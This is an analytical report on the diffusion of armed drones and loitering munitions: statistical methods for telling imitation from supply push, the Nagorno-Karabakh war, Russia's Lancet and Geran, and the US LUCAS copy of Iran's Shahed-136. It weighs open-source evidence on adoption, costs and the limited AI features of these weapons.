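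The American marketing scholar Frank Bass published the standard formula for adoption curves in 1969, to forecast sales of new household goods. Applied to states, the Bass model gives each state that has not yet adopted a chance of adopting this year equal to p + qF, where F is the share of states that have already adopted. The number p is the chance that a state adopts for reasons unconnected with other adopters, such as its own needs or an advertisement. The number q measures how much imitation raises the chance of adoption as more states adopt.

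Suppose 40 states might want a weapon, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.4. The expected number of new adopters in a year is the number of states still without the weapon multiplied by the chance that each one adopts it that year.

| States that have adopted | Share, F | Chance for each remaining state | Expected new adopters that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 4.2 |
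| 30 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 3.1 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 1.5 |

Growth is slow at first because there is hardly anyone to imitate, and slow at the end because hardly anyone is left to convert.

The expected number of new adopters in the row with 10 adopters could be the same without imitation. Suppose the ten states bought the weapon for their own reasons and the other 30 ignore them. A new seller then offers a cheap model on easy terms, which raises each remaining state's chance of buying from 0.01 to 0.11. The expected number of new adopters is 30 × 0.11 = 3.3, as before. An analyst who sees three countries buy the weapon that year cannot tell a demonstration effect from supply push.

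Another year of data helps only a little in telling imitation from the seller's influence. If states imitate each other, the larger share of adopters raises each remaining state's chance of buying to about 0.14, and the expected number of new adopters is 3.8. If only the seller matters, the chance stays at 0.11 and the expected number is 2.9. But the actual count is a whole number that varies by one or two by chance, so a difference of 0.9 is too small to detect. The seller may also cut its price or open a second factory, which would raise its customers' chance of buying and make the two predictions match again.

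An S-shaped curve can arise even with no imitation and no new seller. Suppose the price of a drone falls steadily and each state buys once it can afford one. If a few states are very rich, a few are very poor and most lie in between, purchases will begin slowly, speed up and then tail off. An analyst who fits the Bass formula to that curve will still get a positive value for q, and may report it as the strength of imitation.

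The supply of armed drones has changed in this way at least twice. Drone Wars UK reported in 2022 that nine of the eleven countries that gained armed drones between 2013 and 2018 got them from China. Eleven more countries gained them in the following three years, six from Turkey and three from China. The pace of adoption thus roughly doubled as Turkey became a major exporter, but in the same years Turkish drones also became famous for their use in Libya and in the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh.

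### How a study could separate the battle from the seller

Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann could connect the regime-type result to China because its entry as a seller did not affect all countries equally. Two groups of countries that had been similarly likely to acquire drones before 2011 diverged afterwards, and the group with more to gain from the new seller became the more likely to acquire them. A researcher could study the effect of a battle in the same way, by finding states that were more and less exposed to it and comparing how much each group's rate of adoption changed. Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences design.

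The 30 states without the weapon in the example can be divided into 15 with high exposure to the battle and 15 with low exposure. Before the battle, each has a 0.01 chance a year of acquiring the weapon. If a new seller is the whole explanation, the chance rises by the same amount in both groups, to 0.11. If states copy what they saw, it might rise to 0.18 in the high-exposure group and 0.04 in the low-exposure group. The expected number of adopters is still 3.3 (2.7 in the first group and 0.6 in the second), but the chance has risen by 0.14 more in the high-exposure group.

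The hard part is measuring a state's exposure to a battle, meaning how relevant the battle was to it and how closely its officers could study it. A researcher might count a state as exposed if it relied on the same air defences as the losing side, or had military attachés and training missions with the winner. The measure has to use facts from before the battle, because a state that becomes interested in the weapon will send observers afterwards and would then look exposed only because of that interest.

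Even with a good measure, a rise in drone orders after a battle can have several explanations. A victory also frightens the winner's neighbours, who might buy more of everything, so researchers should check whether they ordered more tanks and artillery at the same time. Sellers may also market their drones harder in the countries that the battle alarmed. If the battle convinced armies of the weapon's value, orders should rise for similar products from firms whose products were not used in it, whereas a sales push by the winner's supplier should mostly raise its own sales.

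Researchers can also go wrong when they date an acquisition. Albania signed its contract for Turkish drones in December 2022 and announced their delivery in March 2024, so a researcher who used the delivery date would tie the decision to the wrong events. Israel is an extreme case. *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (Alparone 2025) dates Israel's armed drones to 2004, when Palestinians began to report strikes, but Israeli officials did not admit to using them until 2022.

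The last obstacle is the small number of cases. In a given year of the example, about two more states adopt drones in the exposed group than in the other. Even if the battle had no effect, two groups of fifteen states would differ by two or more adopters in over a third of years by chance. A convincing study would need data from several years after the battle, or from several battles.

CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) records 633 transfers of military drones between 1995 and September 2023, including gifts and leases. African countries received 33 of them in the 25 years to 2019 and 51 afterwards. Molly Campbell, who compiled the data, attributes Turkey's rise as a supplier to the good press its drones earned in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, which is a demonstration effect, and to its short delivery times, which are a supply push. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate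 the two effects, because both changes happened together and there is no group of less exposed states to compare with.

*The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, by Chávez, measures contact between armed groups rather than states. Among 998 groups between 1995 and 2019, ties to other groups were the strongest predictor of adopting a drone programme, ahead of sponsorship by Iran. This fits the idea that groups emulate each other, but allied groups may also adopt drones because they are alike in other ways, a problem Shalizi and Thomas described, or because an ally supplies them. The finding may not carry over to states, which have larger budgets, slower procurement and access to open arms markets.

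### Forty countries or 118

All of these methods need a list of adopters, and published lists differ widely. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army, states that three countries had armed drones in 2010 and more than 40 had them by 2024. Its next sentence gives today's number as 118, without a source.

The number of owners is very unlikely to have nearly tripled in two years. The figure of 40 is close to the counts of states that own large reusable drones. The figure of 118 probably also includes owners of loitering munitions, one-way attack drones and perhaps small quadcopters that drop grenades. Molloy uses "drone" for any uncrewed aircraft, which would allow this. Drone Wars UK leaves out countries that have only one-way attack drones. Its list omits Tajikistan, for example, which CNAS describes as a customer for Iranian kamikaze drones.

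Counts also depend on how much evidence the compiler requires. The Center for the Study of the Drone (2020), at Bard College, could confirm that 12 of the 95 countries with military drones operated armed ones. Another 22 were acquiring or developing armed drones or had operated them in the past. CNAS (2017) counted more than 30 because it included countries still developing armed drones. Totals can differ even between studies by the same researchers. The Foreign Affairs article implies 21 owners by 2019, while the terrorism study by Schwartz and colleagues covers 18 countries.

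| Who counted | As of | What counts | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for the Study of the Drone | 2020 | Confirmed operators of armed drones | 12 |
| Center for the Study of the Drone | 2020 | The same, plus countries acquiring or developing them and former operators | 34 |
| Drone Wars UK | May 2022 | Reusable, long-endurance armed drones | 26, of which 22 clearly operational |
| CNAS | 2018 to 2023 | Buyers of armed drones from China, Turkey or the United States | 40 |
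| Drone Wars UK | November 2026 | Reusable, long-endurance armed drones | 54 |
| Molloy | 2026 | "Armed military drones", undefined | 118 |

The two figures nearest to 40 measure different things. CNAS counted the countries that bought drones from three sellers, which excludes countries that make their own, such as Iran. Molloy's figure is the number of countries that possess drones.

Even careful lists include doubtful cases. Jordan bought six Chinese drones in 2016, disliked them, tried to sell them and may have withdrawn them, yet Drone Wars UK still lists it. Turkish rather than Somali forces may be flying the drones in Somalia, and Turkey told UN investigators in 2023 that it had delivered none to the Somali authorities. Niger received its drones while its pilots were still in training and the base was unfinished. Few states acquire drones in any one year, so how researchers classify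 cases like these can change a statistical result.

The distinction between armed and unarmed drones is also less clear than it appears in counts of drone owners. The Center for the Study of the Drone describes six common ways that unarmed drones directly help other weapons strike. An army that finds its targets with an unarmed drone and hits them with artillery has adopted much of drone warfare, but it would not appear on any of the lists of armed drone owners. SIPRI notes that one-way attack drones are becoming more like short-range missiles as their guidance and propulsion improve, so the distinction between drones and missiles is becoming less clear too.

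These datasets all record aircraft, with their sellers and dates, rather than military AI. The typical entry is an aircraft flown by a pilot on the ground, such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. Software can change what an aircraft does without changing the data. In 2023, for example, an upgrade allowed France's Reapers to operate over French territory, but the number of French drones stayed the same. An update that let a drone recognise and follow targets would not appear in the data either. The datasets also leave out target-recommendation systems, because these are not aircraft. The studies can therefore show which states obtained aircraft that could carry AI software, but not which of them installed any.

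## Loitering munitions before and after the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war

Datasets on armed drones mostly leave out loitering munitions, so the best evidence on how these weapons spread comes from individual cases. Commentators most often cite the war between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that Armenian forces had held since the 1990s. Azerbaijan retook much of it between 27 September and 10 November 2020, and published many videos of its drones destroying Armenian equipment. By the time of the war, loitering munitions were about thirty years old, and at least eleven states had ordered, developed or fielded them.

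### From the Harpy to a weapon one soldier can carry

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed the Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air-defence radars. Before launch, the crew programs a search area and the radio frequencies of the target radars. The Harpy flies to the area and circles. When its receiver picks up a matching signal, it dives on the source without any further decision by the crew. If the radar goes silent, it breaks off and resumes circling. China, India, South Korea and Turkey all bought versions, according to *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023).

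IAI began work on a successor, the Harop, in the late 1990s and showed it in 2009. It added a camera and a two-way data link, so an operator could look at a target before attacking it. Lighter weapons for infantry and special forces followed, many of them prompted by the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The table shows what the software does and what the operator does in five of these weapons, based mostly on the makers' descriptions.

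| Weapon | Weight and time in the air | What the software does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 130 kg, 9 hours | Flies, searches, selects a radar, dives | Sets the area and the radar frequencies before launch |
| Harop | 135 kg, 9 hours | Flies to the area, tracks the chosen target, dives | Picks the target on video and can call off the attack |
| SkyStriker | 35 kg, 1 to 2 hours | Flies, tracks the chosen target, dives | Marks the target on a screen and can abort until two seconds before impact |
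| Orbiter 1K | 13 kg, 2.5 hours | Flies; early press reports said it could also search and detect | Flies it or watches its video throughout |
| Warmate | 5.3 kg, 1 hour | Follows a route, circles, tracks the chosen target | Inspects the target by daylight or thermal camera |

Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions from firms in ten countries, and at least sixteen states have acquired one or more. Only three of the 24 mainly hunt radars, while fourteen can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people. All can navigate partly on their own, and at least eight are advertised as having software that recognises targets or objects.

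Bode and Watts draw on this catalogue and three wars to argue that military practice with loitering munitions is lowering the standard of human control that armies and governments accept. An operator who launches a loitering munition knows roughly where it will circle but not where or when it will strike. The operator may have only seconds to judge a target on a video feed, and the Polish maker of the Warmate says that one person can control ten of them at once. The lower standard came with the weapons, as Bode and Huelss's account of norms would predict.

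Most of these weapons keep an operator who approves each strike. Bode and Watts acknowledge this and quote Michael Horowitz's remark that the advertised autonomy often amounts to flight corrections on the way to a target that a person has identified. IAI's products moved towards more human control, since the Harop's operator sees the target and the Harpy's crew does not. But a radar of the right frequency is almost certainly a military object, while a truck or a person on foot may not be. The newer weapons therefore need more judgement from their operators than the Harpy did, and the presence of an operator doesn't prove that anyone exercises that judgement.

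One episode suggests that the expected standard of human control has held up, at least in public. The Turkish firm STM used to advertise its Kargu-2, a small quadcopter, as autonomous. After a UN panel suggested in 2021 that forces in Libya might have used it against fighters without immediate human supervision, STM dropped the word and stressed the operator's complete control. Bode and Watts think that STM changed the wording but not the weapon. If so, the firm still expected buyers and the public to want a person in charge. The episode also weakens the catalogue as evidence about practice, because the catalogue relies heavily on manufacturers' brochures. There is solid evidence that targets have widened from radars to people, but the claim that armies now accept less control rests on inference.

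### Azerbaijan in 2016 and 2020

SIPRI reports that Azerbaijan received its first Harops around 2015. During four days of fighting in April 2016, one struck a bus carrying Armenian volunteers and killed seven. Drone Wars' *The use of drones in the ongoing Nagorno-Karabakh conflict* calls this the first use of a loitering munition in combat between states. US special forces had reportedly been using the much smaller Switchblade 300 against insurgents.

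According to Bode and Watts, Azerbaijan had bought roughly 50 Harops, 80 Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers by the end of 2019. The Los Angeles Times (2020) reported a $5 billion order in 2016 for 50 Harops and 100 Orbiter 1Ks. That would be about $33 million each, while a Harpy, a weapon of the same class, costs around $70,000. SIPRI reports that President Ilham Aliyev gave $5 billion as the total for everything Azerbaijan had bought from Israel, which is far more plausible. Azerbaijan also assembled Orbiter 1Ks at home under an Israeli licence.

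In 2020 Azerbaijan used the Harop to attack radars, as IAI had designed it to do. Azerbaijani forces fitted old An-2 biplanes with remote controls and flew them towards the front as bait. Armenian radars revealed their positions by tracking the biplanes, and Harops then dived on the radars.

The best public record of the damage is a list that Oryx (2020), an open-source research site, compiled from photographs and videos. It shows 1,676 Armenian vehicles and heavy weapons lost, of which 844 were destroyed and nearly all the rest captured. Azerbaijan lost 243, of which 139 were destroyed. The list misses losses that nobody photographed or filmed, and it covers Azerbaijani losses less completely because Armenia had few drones to film them.

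Mitzer and Oliemans, who help compile Oryx's list of destroyed equipment, attribute 567 destroyed ground targets to the Bayraktar TB2, a reusable Turkish armed drone, and 74 to loitering munitions. The loitering munitions did more specialised work. Oryx credits them with destroying 18 radars or parts of air-defence missile systems, about a quarter of their total, compared with 25 for the TB2, under a twentieth of its total. Loitering munitions also destroyed all three launchers of the long-range S-300 system for which Oryx could identify the weapon responsible.

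### How much the drones decided

The popular account is that drones won the war. Gulf News titled its article *Azerbaijan's drones owned the battlefield in Nagorno-Karabakh*. An Israeli analysis by Uzi Rubin described unmanned aircraft wearing down a conventional army so that Azerbaijani ground forces could advance.

In *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War*, an article in Military Strategy Magazine, Hecht (2022) compared Oryx's photographic record with the list of destroyed Armenian equipment that Aliyev announced after the war. The photographs covered nearly 60 per cent of Aliyev's total, and drones had destroyed 75 per cent of the items shown. Drones therefore accounted for at least about 45 per cent of the losses Azerbaijan claimed, and probably more.

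Hecht gives two reasons to doubt the popular account that drones won the war alone. First, the 563 drone kills he could confirm average only 13 a day over the 44-day war. (His total leaves out about 85 jeeps, vans and similar vehicles, so it is lower than Mitzer and Oliemans's.) Even if drones also destroyed three quarters of everything else Aliyev claimed, the rate would rise only to 22 a day. Second, Azerbaijan's first ground attacks failed, the later ones met stiff resistance, and it admitted at least 2,900 dead, against nearly 4,000 Armenian dead and missing. Hecht concludes that Azerbaijan could not have succeeded as it did without drones, but that they came nowhere near winning the war alone.

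The casualty figures are the stronger part of this argument. The count of thirteen vehicles a day may understate the drones' effect, because most of the strikes hit artillery, reserves and supply trucks behind the front, and losing one ammunition truck can matter more than its single entry in a list of losses suggests. *The Democratisation of Precision Strike in the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict*, written during the fighting at RUSI, a London defence institute, observed that Armenian units fought well at close quarters but weakened as reinforcements and supplies failed to arrive.

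Hecht also warns against generalising from Armenia's air defences. Most of its missile systems were old models that could not reach or detect aircraft of this size. Only the modern Tor threatened them, and Armenia apparently had six. Hecht thinks an air force as good as Israel's or the United States' would have done at least as well with crewed aircraft, so the war offers few lessons for such forces but many for states that cannot afford them.

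Azerbaijan had used loitering munitions against Armenia in July 2020 with modest results, which complicates any lesson about them from the autumn war. The only new weapon it brought to that war was the TB2, so the TB2 may have made the difference. Hecht notes that Azerbaijan may instead have been sparing with its loitering munitions in July. Nearly all the published strike videos came from TB2 cameras, including some of strikes by loitering munitions, so foreign officers who watched them could easily have credited one weapon with the other's strikes.

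### Who had them, and when

The dates below come mostly from Bode and Watts, whose account stops in early 2023. They are incomplete, since many purchases never become public.

| Period | State | What it ordered, developed or fielded |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2016 | Israel | Harpy, then Harop |
| | China, India, South Korea, Turkey | Harpy purchases, with China's reported by 2002 |
| | United States | An army programme for small munitions from 2008, which chose the Switchblade 300 |
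| | United Kingdom | Fire Shadow, well advanced by 2011, later cancelled |
| | South Korea | Devil Killer, in development in 2012, never in mass production |
| | Azerbaijan | Harop |
| 2016 to 2020 | Azerbaijan | Orbiter 1K and SkyStriker |
| | Poland | Warmate, in service from November 2017 |
| | Turkey | Kargu-2, in service from 2018, and Polish Warmates |
| | Armenia | A home-made type on show in 2018, another used in 2020 |
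| | Russia | KUB in service from 2019, Lancet on show the same year |
| After 2020 | India | More than 100 SkyStrikers, ordered in 2021 |
| | France | Request for the Switchblade 300 in June 2022 |
| | Ukraine | Switchblades and other US types from 2022 |

### Four states and the tests for copying

Armenia had the closest view of loitering munitions because Azerbaijan had used them against it. Armenia showed one of its own at an arms fair in 2018, two years after the bus strike, so the 2020 war cannot have been the cause. It may have been emulating Azerbaijan's Harop or extending its existing work on small drones. Comparing the designs cannot settle which, because no technical details of the type Armenia used in 2020 are public.

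Armenian officers' statements suggest that Armenia was not imitating Azerbaijan. After the July 2020 skirmish, a major-general boasted that his army had destroyed more than a dozen Israeli strike drones within days. An army that believed this had less reason to copy the weapon or to buy better defences against it. Armenia also had less money, with a 2020 military budget of $634 million against Azerbaijan's $2.2 billion. The munitions it did field achieved so little that Hecht treats Azerbaijan as the only side with armed drones.

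India comes closest to passing the tests. Its order for the SkyStriker became public in September 2021, ten months after the war. According to an Indian news report on the order, Azerbaijan had used the weapon extensively against moving vehicles, a claim that Bode and Watts treat as unconfirmed. Journalists, and perhaps the seller, were using the war to explain the purchase. But India already had a loitering munition, the Harpy. According to another report, the army wanted the SkyStriker for missions like Balakot, the Pakistani town near which Indian jets bombed an alleged militant camp in 2019. India had its own reason to want a loitering munition, and the war may have affected which one it bought and how quickly.

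Poland's army had the Warmate three years before the 2020 war, so that war cannot explain why Poland acquired it. The 2016 bus strike is a more plausible influence, but the Warmate is a 5 kg infantry weapon and has little in common with the 135 kg Harop. If WB Group, the Warmate's maker, was following an earlier example, it was more likely the small American types. Poland then became a supplier, selling Warmates to Turkey in 2018.

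**The United Kingdom** developed Fire Shadow before any state had used a loitering munition against another, but dropped it before it entered service. Britain was evidently interested in such weapons without a wartime demonstration. This limits what the tests can show about the other states too, because a war may lead a ministry to revive an old requirement and present it as a new lesson.

A state can also study a war closely without adopting its weapons. The Lithuanian land forces wrote a study of the war before the end of 2020, and *Multi-dimensional assessment of the Second Nagorno-Karabakh War* (Bivainis, 2022) draws on that study for its account of the fighting. The study is evidence of exposure to the war, but evidence of a demonstration effect would also require a later weapons order or a change in training.

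### Russia's Lancet

The Russian firm ZALA Aero publicly showed the Lancet, now the most heavily documented loitering munition, in June 2019. That was more than a year before the Karabakh war, so Russia did not take the idea from that war. ZALA's earlier KUB entered service the same year, after reported tests in Syria. Russia's own campaign in Syria and the loitering munitions that several countries were already selling are likelier influences than Azerbaijan's campaign.

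Loitering munitions came into large-scale use after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) reports that open-source trackers had documented roughly 2,800 strikes by Russian Lancets by mid-2024, and that each weapon cost $30,000 to $35,000. Russia claimed that 77.7 per cent had hit their targets, which included self-propelled guns, radars and air-defence launchers often worth millions. The Lancet was still in use in January 2026, when one destroyed a German-made Gepard anti-aircraft gun near Kharkiv.

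The hit rate deserves little trust, because trackers work largely from videos that Russian units choose to release, and a unit has no reason to publish a miss. If the claimed rate refers to the 2,800 tracked strikes, about 2,180 of them were hits. If Russian units also launched, say, 1,200 Lancets that missed and did not release the footage, the true rate would be about 54 per cent. A hit may also damage a vehicle without destroying it. Ruzic concedes that secrecy makes failure rates hard to verify, yet still uses these figures to make the strong claim that shortages caused by sanctions forced Russia into better choices than Western procurement makes. The strike count supports a narrower claim, that Russia can build and use the weapon in large numbers.

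Ruzic describes engineers at ZALA responding within weeks to front-line complaints about range, warhead and video links. Russia was learning from its own combat, and the improvements also give it something to sell. At the Dubai Airshow in 2025, its exporters showed a Lancet with a range of 45 kilometres and double the endurance. Any army that buys it will probably have seen the videos from Ukraine first, and the seller will use them to promote it.

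### Orders after the war

The TB2, a Turkish armed drone, is a useful comparison because it was used in the same war and appeared in the same videos. Turkey had turned to building its own drones after the United States refused to sell it armed ones, and it delivered at least five TB2s to Azerbaijan shortly before the fighting. CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh* (2020) cites reports of a sale as late as June 2020. Since 2021, no single loitering munition has attracted as many first-time buyers as Turkey's armed drones.

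Part of the gap must come from supply. The TB2 had one maker, which could turn interest in the war into orders. Interest in loitering munitions was divided among dozens of products, and a state could often build its own. The war probably also contributed, since the TB2 destroyed nearly eight times as many confirmed targets as loitering munitions did and filmed most of the rest. But the TB2 had also been used in Syria and Libya within the previous year, so even its sales can't be attributed to Karabakh alone.

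Poland fielded its own loitering munition three years before the war, so the war cannot have caused that decision. In May 2021, six months after the war, Poland signed a contract for 24 TB2 armed drones. The war may well have hastened that purchase, although Poland had other reasons to buy them because it borders Russia.

Karabakh could have influenced other states' decisions about loitering munitions for only fifteen months before Russia invaded Ukraine and gave armies a larger and closer war to learn from. France requested Switchblades in June 2022, three months after the United States had promised them to Ukraine, so its request is almost no evidence of Azerbaijan's influence. India placed its order within the fifteen months, but few other orders that we can date fall in that period. A weapon that takes years to develop could hardly have gone from first idea to service in that time.

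The growth in producers is just as hard to attribute. The analyst Dan Gettinger counted ten states making loitering munitions in 2017 and almost 24 by mid-2022. Without a count from late 2020, we can't tell whether the increase sped up after the war. Some of the new producers must have started work well before Azerbaijan attacked, as Armenia and Russia did.

The evidence is therefore consistent with a demonstration effect on when states ordered and which products they chose. The effect appears strongest for the TB2 and may also be present in India's SkyStriker purchase. There is little evidence that Azerbaijan's use of loitering munitions created other armies' demand for them, since Poland, Turkey and Russia would have had them in service even without the 2020 war.

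## The Shahed drone and its copies in Russia and the United States

Foreign armies could watch drone videos from Nagorno-Karabakh, but with Iran's Shahed-136 they also had wreckage to take apart. Iran also sold Russia the know-how to build the drone. Little more than four years after Iran unveiled it, Russia was making it by the thousand and US forces were firing their own version at Iran. The American copy is the clearest case of emulation in this field, because the borrowed shape is easy to see and US commanders have said where they got it.

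The Shahed-136 weighs about 200 kg and has a triangular (delta) wing with a propeller at the back. It flies at around 180 km/h and carries up to 50 kg of explosive. Estimates in CSIS's *Shahed-131 and 136* put its range at 1,000 to 2,500 km and its cost at $20,000 to $50,000. Iran showed it in an exercise in December 2021, two years after the smaller Shahed-131 was used in an attack on Saudi oil facilities.

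### An Iranian, Israeli or German design

In the 1980s the West German firm Dornier designed the Drohne Anti-Radar, a 110 kg delta-winged drone meant to dive on Soviet radars. According to site36, a German website, Germany dropped the project and Israel Aerospace Industries took over the concept, developing it into the Harpy. Iran's Shahed Aviation Industries copied the Harpy in the mid-2010s and added satellite navigation to make the Shahed-131, according to *Uninhabited Middle East*, from the London defence institute IISS. The Shahed-136 followed, with a larger airframe and a stronger engine.

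No official source has confirmed that Iran based the Shahed-136 on Israel's Harpy drone. Techtime's *Israeli Concept, Iranian Drone, American Copy* (2026) suggests the Harpy could have reached Iran through China, which bought Harpys in 1994, or through Israeli drones that went astray in Azerbaijan, on Iran's border. It adds that a competent engineer could reproduce the wing, the rear engine and the rocket-assisted launch without having a Harpy to take apart. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *Who Copied Who* lists the Shahed-136 as an original Iranian design.

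Israel cannot have based the Harpy on an abandoned German design, because the Harpy first flew in 1989 and Germany did not end Dornier's drone project until 1994. If Israel borrowed from Dornier, it did so while both drones were in development. Some accounts trace the Harpy to a South African design instead. The Shahed-136 has a better-documented German link in its engine, an Iranian copy of the Limbach L550.

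The Shahed still seems more likely than not to descend from the Harpy, because Iran had experience copying foreign drones that came down on its territory. IISS describes how Shahed Aviation Industries reverse-engineered an Israeli Hermes 200 that had crash-landed in Iran, and later built several drones inspired by an American RQ-170 that came down there in 2011. But Iran left out the Harpy's ability to hunt for radars, so it copied at most the device and put it to a cheaper and simpler use.

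### Russia buys the drone, then rebuilds it

Russia received its first Iranian Shahed drones in mid-August 2022, six months into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 13 September, Ukrainian forces recovered one near Kupiansk that was marked with the Russian name Geran-2. According to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, a Russian delegation travelled to Iran about two months later to settle a $1.75 billion deal for production at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan. The factory began by assembling Iranian parts.

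Russia's acquisition of the Shahed was a purchase followed by a transfer from a partner, so it belongs with those routes more than with emulation. Russia may well have noticed what Iran's drones had done in Saudi Arabia, but it was also fighting a long war and Iran was willing to sell. *Iran's Shahed-136 One-Way Attack Drone* (Reed, 2026) gives the deal's target as 6,000 drones, which works out at about $290,000 each if we ignore the know-how that Russia was also buying. It puts the price per drone at roughly $200,000 in 2022 and $70,000 by 2025, when Russia was making nearly 90 per cent of the Geran at home.

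Estimates of Russian output differ by a factor of three. Reed reports about 170 drones a day at Alabuga by spring 2025. Defense One's *Shahed drone meets clone in US war on Iran* cites an estimate equivalent to about 50 a day. Some totals probably include decoys, and some leave out a second factory at Izhevsk. Russia launched more than 3,000 strike drones a month in late 2025, so its output was at least 100 a day unless it was drawing on large stocks.

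Other recipients of Iranian drones could not do this. The Houthis in Yemen also fly the Shahed-136, but IISS reports that they have produced only simpler Iranian designs themselves. Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity explains this contrast well.

Russia then changed almost everything inside the airframe, mostly in response to its own losses. The Geran navigates by satellite signals, which Ukraine jams. Russia responded with antennas whose multiple receiving elements can cancel interference from particular directions. An antenna can deal with one fewer jammer than it has elements, so eight elements can deal with seven jammers. The Iranian receiver had four elements. A Chinese antenna with eight was flying on Gerans by January 2025, and one with 16 by March.

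The first Gerans flew only to fixed coordinates and had no contact with their crews after launch. In November 2023 Ukrainians found one with a 4G modem in a 3D-printed box, taped to the tail fin along with a power bank. Early in 2025 a standard version appeared, with a small Raspberry Pi computer and two Chinese modems. That summer Russia added radios that let each drone relay signals for the others, so an operator could watch live video from a Geran deep inside Ukraine, look for a target and change the drone's course. Russia changed how it used the drones as a result.

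Making the drone faster was harder. A jet-powered Shahed from Iran reached Ukraine in January 2024, and Russia's own version, the Geran-3, used a Chinese turbojet to reach about 480 km/h. The old airframe was not strong enough for that speed, so in 2026 Russia, by then copying very little from Iran, introduced the Geran-4, with a reinforced body, and the Geran-5, which looks more like a cruise missile.

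### The United States copies the airframe

The best evidence on why the United States wanted its own version of the Shahed is Michael Horowitz's account in *How America’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Suddenly Became An “Indispensable” Weapon* (Altman, 2026). Horowitz ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities from 2022 to 2024. The United States obtained a Shahed from Ukraine in early 2024, and the idea of an American version reached him that May. He said the thousands of Shaheds Russia had launched by then had shown the world what the drone could do. His office persuaded the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, that the price, which he recalled as tens of millions of dollars, made it a risk worth taking.

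Horowitz was close to the decision, and his account describes a demonstration effect. The date also fits the drone's eighteen-month development. He was an advocate for the project and was speaking after it had become popular, so he may have made the story neater than it was. But he also said his office was already looking for cheap weapons to make up for munitions shortages, which weakens the case for copying. He called LUCAS "not necessarily the only plausible example" of what it wanted. The Pentagon would probably have bought some cheap long-range drone anyway, but Iran's design and Russia's use of it most likely determined which one it bought and led it to buy sooner.

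Accounts differ on which airframe the engineers copied. Techtime reports that the Arizona firm SpektreWorks worked from a Shahed captured in the Middle East, and Admiral Cooper's boast about capturing and gutting one fits that account better than it fits Horowitz's. The engineers may have used several airframes. Either way, the Americans copied an Iranian drone that they had mainly watched Russia use.

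SpektreWorks showed its LUCAS drone in the Pentagon courtyard in July 2025. LUCAS was first used in combat on 28 February 2026, and that day CENTCOM described its drones as "modeled after Iran's Shahed drones". A CENTCOM official would not tell Defense One how many it had, saying only that the squadron "could be 100 or 2,000".

LUCAS, the American copy, is much smaller than the Shahed. *SpektreWorks LUCAS* (Parsch, 2025) lists the target drone from which LUCAS was developed at 81.5 kg, well under half the Shahed's weight, with a range of more than 650 km. Techtime reports that LUCAS carries an 18 kg warhead. The Americans kept the Shahed's shape, its cheap engine and the idea of firing large numbers, but gave up range and explosive power, which makes LUCAS harder to explain as imitation for its own sake.

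Some LUCAS drones, the American copies, also carry a camera and a satellite terminal so that a distant operator can redirect them in flight. They connect through SpaceX satellites, and TWZ's *Cost To Link LUCAS Kamikaze Drones To Starlink Highlights Pentagon’s Ever-Growing Dependence* relays a Reuters report that the monthly fee per drone rose from $5,000 to $25,000. The Pentagon disputes the report. If it is right, a month of service costs nearly as much as the drone, which reduces the savings that made the Shahed worth copying.

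### How much AI the copies carry

Most of these changes are ordinary electronics, such as an anti-jamming antenna that filters signals or a video link that puts a person back in control. The AI features are newer and much harder to verify, as the table shows.

| Feature | Does it involve AI? | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-jamming antennas on the Geran | No | Strong: dated wreckage shows each version |
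| Modems and relay radios on the Geran | No, an operator steers by video | Strong: on all series by early 2026, according to CSIS |
| Camera with built-in computer vision, on some Gerans | Yes, if crews use that function | Ukrainians have found the camera, which does not show what crews do with it |
| Nvidia Jetson computer on an Iranian-made Shahed | Probably, for processing images on board | Thin: a 2025 report that IISS repeats |
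| "Autonomous coordination" between LUCAS drones | Possibly | A US official's phrase and the maker's claim, with no details |
| Hivemind software for LUCAS | Yes | Good for the contract, weak for performance |

IISS thinks the Shahed with the Nvidia computer had probably been tested in combat in Ukraine. If so, improvements are also going back to Iran, as part of a wider exchange of military knowledge among Russia, Iran, China and North Korea.

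Newdick (2026), in *U.S. Military’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability*, reported in May that the Pentagon had chosen Hivemind, software made by the American firm Shield AI, to let one operator direct a group of LUCAS drones. The drones would share out tasks, avoid defences and keep going when jamming cuts their links, while a person would still decide whether to strike. The firm planned flight tests from July and a demonstration in the autumn. Shield AI's president said that its software had raised the hit rate of one-way drones in Ukraine from 10% to 100%, but this is the company's own claim, and nobody has published the launch data behind it. The LUCAS drones that struck Iran in February flew without Hivemind, so we can learn almost nothing about AI from their combat record, which is evidence about a cheap airframe with a satellite link.

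### Confirmed copies and lookalikes

Russia and the United States are the only states outside Iran that have clearly reproduced the Shahed-136. Russia builds it under licence, and US officials have acknowledged that the United States reverse-engineered it. A triangular wing is poor evidence that another state's drone is a copy.

China showed its Feilong-300D at an air show in 2024. CSIS calls it a copycat, and it may be one, but Techtime mentions reports that China reverse-engineered its Harpys into its own drone, the ASN-301. A Chinese delta-wing drone could therefore derive from the Harpy rather than from an Iranian design. This is Galton's problem again, since Iran and China may have drawn on a common source. India has also owned Harpys for years, so the same doubt applies to any Indian drone of this shape.

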